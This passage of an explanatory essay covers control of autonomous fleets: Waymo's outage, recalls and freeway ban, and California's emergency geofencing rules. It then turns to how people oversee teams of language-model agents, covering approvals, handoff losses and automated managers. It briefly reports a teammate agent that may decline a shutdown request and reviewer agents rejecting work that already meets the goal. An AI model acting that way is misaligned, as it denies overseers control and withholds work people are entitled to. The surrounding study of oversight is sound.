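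This can happen quickly, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per answer, so together they can answer 2,400 requests an hour. On a normal day, 1,000 cars send one request an hour each, and the staff are busy 42 percent of the time. In a power cut, each car sends four an hour. After an hour, 1,600 requests are waiting, and a car that asks then will wait 40 minutes. A real queue could grow faster, because a stopped car can block another car, which may need help too. The basic fan-out formula leaves out such queues.

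Waymo emphasises that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. City officials say more than 1,000 cars got stuck, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, which relays a WIRED report on a private meeting between officials and federal regulators. Most moved again after a few minutes, but people had to move 60 of them by hand. Both accounts can be true. If each stuck car stopped once at a dark signal, there was about one failure for every seven successful crossings, although some cars probably stopped because of the traffic.

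The company eventually paused service in the area, after city officials had urged residents to stay off the streets. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves to avoid adding them all to traffic at once. A pause works on cars that can still move, but does little for one stuck in a junction waiting for an answer.

As a longer-term remedy, Waymo sent the whole fleet new software that gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This is sensible because the company can distinguish a district-wide power cut from a single failed signal, which a car at one dark light can't do. The update should also shorten the queue. In the example above, either halving the requests to two per car or raising the number of assistants from 20 to 34 would bring the requests back within the staff's capacity.

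Fewer requests also means fewer human checks at junctions where the traffic lights are out. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often assistants had told a car that its choice was wrong, a figure Waymo's account doesn't include. If they almost always agreed with the car, the checks mainly caused delay.

A worse emergency could cut the fleet off from its staff altogether. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, and raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen cars after an earthquake, flood or fire. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. California's revised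 rules partly address this by requiring applicants for a driverless testing permit to use a backup communications network and describe what the cars will do if the link fails, but a description is weaker than the proof Koopman wants.

### Faults that need new software

In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had passed school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The fix was a software update.

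Closing areas to the cars would not have been a practical solution to that problem. School buses stop on ordinary streets all over a city, so the company would have had to close every bus route or take its cars off the road whenever buses were running. Remote staff couldn't have fixed it either, since they mostly help when a car requests it, and a car that doesn't recognise the rule when it passes a bus wouldn't request help. The company had to change how the driving software behaved around school buses.

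Freeway roadworks are an in-between case, because a company can stop the dangerous behaviour there by keeping its cars off freeways, but this doesn't make the software any better at recognising roadworks. Waymo began driving passengers on California freeways in November 2025. By the following June, it had reported more than a dozen times its cars had entered closed freeway work zones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). It paused freeway rides in May, recalled about 3,800 cars in June and returned to the freeways in July, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* describes.

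The update didn't solve the problem. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. On 11 November the DMV banned the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard". The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

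The ban came six days after the first of those incidents, while the attempt to fix the software had taken about two months and failed. The difference supports the argument that managers need controls that don't depend on new training. Such controls have limits, though, because a closure can last for months if engineers can't find the underlying fault.

Waymo says that overall its vehicles have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and that no one was hurt and no vehicle crashed in the Route 101 incidents. The Los Angeles Times also finds that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Those figures measure ordinary driving. A fleet can drive well and still fail to respond to a police officer, much as the cooking agents could be good at meals or at orders without being good at both.

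### The emergency geofencing law

In 2024 California passed AB 1777, which gives emergency officials a direct way to clear robotaxis from an area. Its main duties took effect on 1 July 2026. Officials can send an "emergency geofencing message", which the text published by FindLaw defines as a message that identifies a place and directs driverless cars to leave or avoid it because of an emergency. The place can be a street address, a junction or a set of coordinates. Police officers, firefighters and dispatchers are among those who may send one of these messages.

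Suppose a dispatcher learns of a gas leak. The dispatcher messages the company, naming the junction and asking it to keep its vehicles away for two hours. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. If the leak takes longer to repair, the dispatcher can extend the period.

The law and the DMV's rules set several other deadlines.

| The company's duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
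| Answer an emergency official's call to a dedicated phone line | 30 seconds |
| Connect an official beside a car to a remote operator through the car's voice link | 30 seconds |
| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area after a geofencing message | 2 minutes |
| Pass a police notice of a traffic violation to the DMV | 72 hours |
| Give an official who wants to send geofencing messages what they need to do so | 30 business days |

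The 72-hour deadline comes from *Vehicle Code section 38752*, as published by Public.Law. When a car has no driver to ticket, officers issue a notice to the company, and the DMV can use records of these notices when it decides on permits.

The remote operator who answers an official must be able to immobilise the car, make it move as the official directs, or let the official move it. The law also requires the person on the phone line to have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads". No one can follow a thousand cars at once, so in practice this must mean having a display that lets them quickly find the car in question.

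All these deadlines start with a call, message or notice from an official. The rules set no maximum time for responding to a car's request for help. The company only has to describe how it assigns these requests and how it decides how many staff should be available. A backlog like the one in San Francisco would break a deadline in the table only if it also delayed the company's response to officials.

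### Two minutes to give the order

The two-minute deadline applies to sending the direction, and the law sets no deadline for the last car to leave. A car with a passenger may need several minutes to drive out, and one stuck in a jam may not get out at all.

The California DMV (2025) first proposed a stronger rule, under which cars could not operate in a closed area until the agency that had closed it allowed them back. Commenters objected that this went beyond AB 1777, and the DMV agreed. Under the final rule, the company must direct its fleet to stay away for the period given in the message and any extension.

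The draft would have kept an area closed until an official reopened it, so the company would have lost some rides if the official forgot. Under the final rule, closures expire by themselves, so robotaxis could return to a fire that is still burning if a busy incident commander forgets to extend the closure. The draft seems safer, and a compromise might have required the company to check with the agency before sending its cars back.

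The DMV's public announcement of 28 April 2026, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), is closer to the draft than to the adopted rule. It states that cars already in the zone must leave, no others may enter, and violations may lead to restrictions on a permit or its suspension. The adopted rule mentions only directing the fleet, so a company that sent the direction in time but whose cars drove in anyway could plausibly argue that it had complied. The DMV would still have a separate power to limit a fleet's size, location, speed or operation in certain weather when public safety requires it.

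The geofencing power is also narrower than a city might want. It covers only "sudden" and "unexpected" emergencies, so residents tired of empty robotaxis circling their street at night can't use it, and neither can a city planning a street festival. They would have to persuade the company or the DMV. The law deals well with environmental shocks and with social change that turns violent, as in Los Angeles, but it does little when people's views change gradually.

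Assemblymember Ting's office (2024), which sponsored the bill, calls the system "opt-in" because an official must first tell a company that they want to use it. The company then has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. A city that gave notice on the day the law took effect might have waited until mid-August, after robotaxis had again disrupted traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks.

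There seems to be no public count of geofencing messages sent since July 2026, so it is unclear how many cities have signed up or how quickly streets have emptied. The clearest recorded use of the new rules in 2026 is the freeway ban, which the DMV imposed itself. The DMV now requires companies to report cases in which a car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. Similar reports on each geofencing message, including when the last car left, would show whether the power works.

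### Objections from companies and cities

The companies won several changes to the rules. They objected to the draft on closed areas, the permits for remote assistants, and a duty to let emergency officials move a car. Some cars have no manual controls for a firefighter to use, and the DMV limited the duty to cars with an override system. In a car without one, the firefighter has to rely on a remote operator, which makes the 30-second deadline more important.

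Cities mostly complain that they can't reach anyone at the robotaxi companies. The San Francisco Fire Department welcomed AB 1777 as "critical first steps". But Jalopnik reports that officials have waited up to three minutes for a connection in some emergencies, and that in one San Francisco incident a caller spent 53 minutes on Waymo's emergency line. Calls about frozen cars also take up the lines people use to report heart attacks and fires. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, but training does little to shorten these waits.

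Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, also told federal regulators that she was seeing "backsliding" in behaviour that had improved. The cause isn't public. If software updates are responsible, a city can't assume that a fault will stay fixed, and has good reason to want a control that works the same way after every update.

Other laws are adding to these duties. Texas introduced licensing and emergency response plans in 2026 after robotaxis blocked emergency crews (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). California's SB 1246, which takes effect in July 2028, will penalize companies if a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes and require them to have technicians nearby (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). That is the only one of these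 measures aimed at cars like the 60 that people had to move by hand in San Francisco, since a car that can't move can't leave an area, however quickly the company passes on a geofencing message.

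## Directing teams of language-model agents

The manager of a team of language-model agents can try any order they can express in a sentence, whereas a robotaxi company can give its fleet only a few kinds of order, such as leaving an area or parking.

A language model, such as Claude or GPT, is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent built on such a model as a loop. The model writes what to do next, and ordinary code around it, called the harness, carries that out, for example by running a program or sending an email. The result goes back to the model and the loop starts again. The harness can also pause for a person's approval.

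People set up a team mostly by writing down what each agent is for. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), each agent has a model, a written role, a set of tools, a list of agents it can message and sometimes a first task. A new task or message wakes an idle agent. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a commercial version, still experimental and off by default, for the company's programming agent. A lead agent splits the job into tasks, starts the other agents (called teammates) and puts the tasks on a shared list. Anthropic recommends three to five teammates for most work.

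Suppose the warehouse firm uses a team of language-model agents to plan its evenings. One agent assigns orders to stations, another books trucks and a third writes to customers. To keep the promise to the neighbours, the manager types an instruction that the two stations by the houses must stay idle after ten.

This can work without retraining because the sentence becomes part of the model's input. The agents in the collection game could use a map only because their designers had included maps in training. A language model has learned to respond to written instructions in general, so nobody had to foresee an order about quiet stations. The agents in a team are also often copies of one model that coordinate by writing to each other rather than through habits from joint training. This makes it easier to replace a member or change a role. But it also makes delegation depend on how well the lead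 describes each task (*SemaClaw*, 2026).

### What a manager can change during a run

A manager can write to the lead, or open a teammate's record of its work and write to that teammate directly. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a system that passes new messages to a running agent without restarting it. According to the same paper, OpenAI's Codex lets users choose whether a message waits in a queue or steers the work immediately. The robot systems described earlier did not offer this choice.

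An agent can receive a message and still not act on it properly. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six strong models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. The agents often kept using assumptions from the old request, or gave answers that didn't fit the new one.

Limiting an agent's tools is a firmer control than giving it instructions. A reviewing agent that has only read tools can't change a file, whatever anyone writes to it. Claude Code users can set these limits in a role's definition. While a teammate is running, they can't change its model, but they can change which actions need permission.

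Approval points let a person review an agent's action before it takes effect. In LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, the program can pause before chosen actions until a person approves, edits or rejects them. In a Claude Code team, the teammates' requests for approval appear in the lead's session for the person to answer, and no agent can consent on the person's behalf. The exception is plans, which the software approves automatically when a teammate submits them.

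The manager can also attach hand-written checks to the task list. The warehouse firm could add a short program that keeps the evening schedule marked as incomplete if it uses the two stations after ten. This would catch the mistake even if the agents ignored the instruction.

The person can stop a teammate by selecting it and pressing a key. The person can also ask the lead to have it shut down, but the teammate may decline and give a reason, and even if it agrees, it finishes its current step first, so the key is the better choice in an emergency.

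### What gets lost between agents

A manager's instructions often reach other agents second-hand, through a lead agent. In Claude Code, a new teammate receives a brief written by the lead, but not the lead's conversation with the manager. If the lead leaves out a detail, such as which stations are quiet, the teammate that assigns stations won't know it. A standing rule is safer in the project's instruction file, which every teammate loads at the start. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that each brief state the exact question, the permitted sources and actions, what counts as success, and when to stop and report uncertainty.

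*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of teams doing office work, found that agents sometimes didn't delegate, left out information that the next agent needed, or delegated too early. In one case, an agent asked for a code test before creating the branch that would hold the code. The test failed, and the agent didn't ask again after creating the branch.

Small losses of the manager's intent add up as a task passes from agent to agent. If each handoff preserves that intent with probability 1 − ε, the share lost after k handoffs is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with an ε of 3 percent, which gives a loss of 14.1 percent after five handoffs and 26.3 percent after ten. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) estimates the loss from 1,642 labelled logs of agent teams, leaving out systems whose handoffs could not be counted.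 The estimate comes to about 6 percent per handoff, or 27 percent after five. That is probably too high, because the calculation treats every misdirected task as a total loss, and agents usually return something useful.

Strong models lose much less information when they only have to pass a message on. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) sent briefs of twelve facts through six agents in a row. With a strong model, at least 97.3 percent of the facts survived in every message format, compared with between 61 and 82 percent with a small model. The strong model didn't need a rigid format, since telling it to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly preserved everything. Zeng also cites a study in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 percent over five stages, and suggests the results differ because the agents in that study had to transform the content, which is closer to what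 a lead agent does.

Instructions are more fragile than facts when agents pass them on, because a paraphrase can keep the subject but turn a requirement into a preference. For example, "must stay idle after ten" might become "the neighbours would prefer less noise in the evening". Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using simulated company requests that had an unmet condition, such as sending out a document that still needed security approval. One step identified the condition correctly, another wrote the handoff, and an agent that saw the handoff but not the full rules chose what to do.

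| How the handoff treated the condition | Condition lost its force | Next agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Stated it in full | 0% | 0% |
| Left it for someone else to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Absorbed it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly described it as low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Summarised it several times in a row | 97.2% | 31.9% |

A plain statement that work must stop made the most difference. In a related test, agents with unrepaired handoffs chose the forbidden action 81.2 percent of the time. Adding only a stop label lowered this to zero, while adding only the missing condition lowered it to 73.4 percent. Telling the last agent to check for authorisation also worked well, but the handoffs stayed just as damaged, which a manager who looked only at the results would not have noticed.

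These rates show how badly a handoff can go, but they don't measure how often that happens in ordinary work. Sun and colleagues designed several of the handoffs to put pressure on the condition, and the last agent's default rule was not to stop for a caveat alone.

Information also gets lost when agents report back to the lead. In the search systems that *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examined, the lead received only the other agents' final replies, so it couldn't see which web pages had failed to load. On questions where this happened, a single agent was right about 73 percent of the time, and teams were right 52 to 54 percent of the time. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) followed 9,016 tasks that a lead handed out. Of these, 87.1 percent finished normally and 5.5 percent were still running when the lead gave its final answer. Accuracy was 76.0 percent when none of the helping agents failed and 47.7 percent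 when five or more did, though hard questions may cause both failed tasks and wrong answers.

Reorganising a team of agents may not reduce its failures much. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of debates between agents running on open-weight models, found no significant reduction in the overall failure rate from going from three agents to seven, giving agents explicit roles or adding a hierarchy. Letting the agents look up evidence cut the rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent on two sets of questions.

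### How people supervise in practice

Most of the evidence about supervision comes from programmers, and much of it from Anthropic, which can analyse how people use Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, from a period when Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. New users switched to fully automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions.

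Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions may have a simpler cause. Experienced users may set longer jobs, which would give them more time to interrupt each turn.

People gave missing technical information or corrections in 32 percent of interruptions, complained that the agent was slow or doing too much in 17 percent, and changed the requirements in only 5 percent. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves people little time to change their minds. They would have more time with a team that works through the night.

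Having people approve an agent's actions one at a time is a weak check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work during which a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request, and only 13.6 percent of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and 5 percent after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

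Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making the automated check the default. The testers also had none of their own files at risk and might have been more careful at work. But independent evidence is consistent with it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026, in which 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was still 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code.

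Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were less careful about approving agents' actions. Seventy percent of them often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of other developers. Heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more casually, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

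In the same survey, 83 percent of the developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63 percent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, which helps explain why attention runs short. Developers most often stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task. The figures are self-reports from people recruited online, so they are better evidence of habits than of exact rates.

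A team makes the problem worse because every teammate's requests go to the same person. The Claude Code handbook gives a default limit of twenty helper agents running at once. If each asked for permission every five minutes, the person would have 15 seconds to answer each request and no time for anything else.

Supervisors need to know the job, but they don't need to be programmers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. Sessions by novices at the task ended in verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people with at least intermediate knowledge. Among sessions that produced code, software professionals succeeded 34 percent of the time and everyone else 29 percent. A language model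 rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so clear writing alone may have raised both ratings.

### Managers that are programs

If people can't keep up, a program could manage the team instead. In *M3RL*, Shu and Tian (2018) trained an early manager of this kind with reinforcement learning. Its simulated workers had their own preferences and skills, which the manager could not see. The manager offered each worker a contract with a goal and a bonus for reaching it, and the worker pursued whichever goal was worth most to it, counting the bonus.

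In one test, a worker valued its favourite resource at 1 and every other resource at 0. For each resource a worker collected under contract, the manager earned 3 minus the worker's bonus of 1 or 2. A bonus of 1 for a different resource only made it as attractive as the favourite, while a bonus of 2 made the worker switch and left the manager with 1. Some workers accepted contracts for resources they couldn't collect, so the manager tracked how often each worker finished each goal at each bonus.

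The trained manager coped with unfamiliar workers and changes in the team without altering the workers' policies. However, most of the workers were hand-written programs designed to respond to bonuses, so the result provides little evidence about directing agents that have learned their behaviour.

People can give language-model agents tasks in writing, without offering a bonus. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) propose a Manager Agent that would direct both AI agents and people. A person would set the goals and oversee the work, while the Manager Agent handled the details. They model this as a partially observable stochastic game, ⟨I, S, b⁰, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}⟩, where I is the set of agents, S is the set of states, b⁰ gives the probabilities of the starting states, Aᵢ is the set of actions agent i can take, Oᵢ is what it can observe, P gives the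 probabilities of the next state and observations, and Rᵢ is agent i's reward. In a Dec-POMDP all agents share one reward, but here each can have its own, since an employee and a company may want different things.

A state has five parts:

- G is the graph of tasks, which records which tasks must wait for others.
- W is the set of workers, with their skills, availability and cost.
- C is the record of messages.
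- X is the collection of documents, code and other work produced so far.
- U is the set of weights that the person in charge puts on aims such as cost, speed and quality.

The Manager Agent can inspect tasks, change the graph, assign work and send messages. Its reward depends on U, with penalties for breaking constraints. U is part of the state, so it can change during the work, and the manager may see only part of it. The model can therefore represent a change of mind like the warehouse firm's promise. Masters and colleagues leave open the question of how a manager could follow such changes without costly retraining.

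They also built a simulator, MA-Gym, with 20 workflows such as contract negotiations and marketing campaigns, and tested three managers based on GPT-5. One picked actions at random, another reasoned step by step about what to do next, and the third assigned every task at the start and then left the workers alone. The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Manager | Goals achieved | Constraints kept |
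|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| All tasks assigned at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The manager that delegated once achieved more than the reasoning manager that kept managing, and it finished sooner in 16 of the 20 workflows. The reasoning manager took 46.9 simulated hours on average, partly because tasks had to wait for simulated human workers. It kept to constraints better, especially in work with many documents and audits. No manager did well on goals, constraints and time together.

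GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the scores are out of date. The experiment also had no human manager, so it can't show whether a person would have done better. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, tests how well a single model manages others, with 72 updates that arrive partway through the work. Its score multiplies correctness by a factor that depends partly on whether the managing model gave its helpers only the access they needed.

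### A program or a person in charge

The best argument for automated managers is that people don't pay enough attention when they have to make hundreds of small decisions. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions where people approved actions manually and 2.4 percent of those with an automated check. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) cites a study in which an AI manager improved the performance of human teams, but describes the evidence on teams of AI agents as contradictory.

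Someone still has to tell an automated manager what people want. Anthropic's check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Scheduling a delivery to a noisy station at eleven at night is none of these, so the check would probably allow it until a user wrote a rule against it, as the software allows.

Adding a manager adds another handoff, where a requirement can be mistakenly passed on as optional. An AI manager can also make mistakes of its own. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes reviewer agents rejecting results that already meet the goal, because they put their role as checkers ahead of the overall task.

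Masters and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which a human worker takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. They suggest that logs of the manager's actions could show who really had control. Someone would have to keep and read those logs, but only 20 percent of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited what their agents did.

A sensible division is for software to check individual actions while a person sets the goals, reads the plans and keeps the power to stop the team. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission requests, which suggests that they do read the plans. In the developer survey, 65 percent also wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 11 of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026) preferred check-ins at key milestones. Claude Code's teams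 don't yet offer such a check-in for teammates' plans, so a manager who wants to read a plan before the work starts has to tell the teammate to wait and rely on it to do so.
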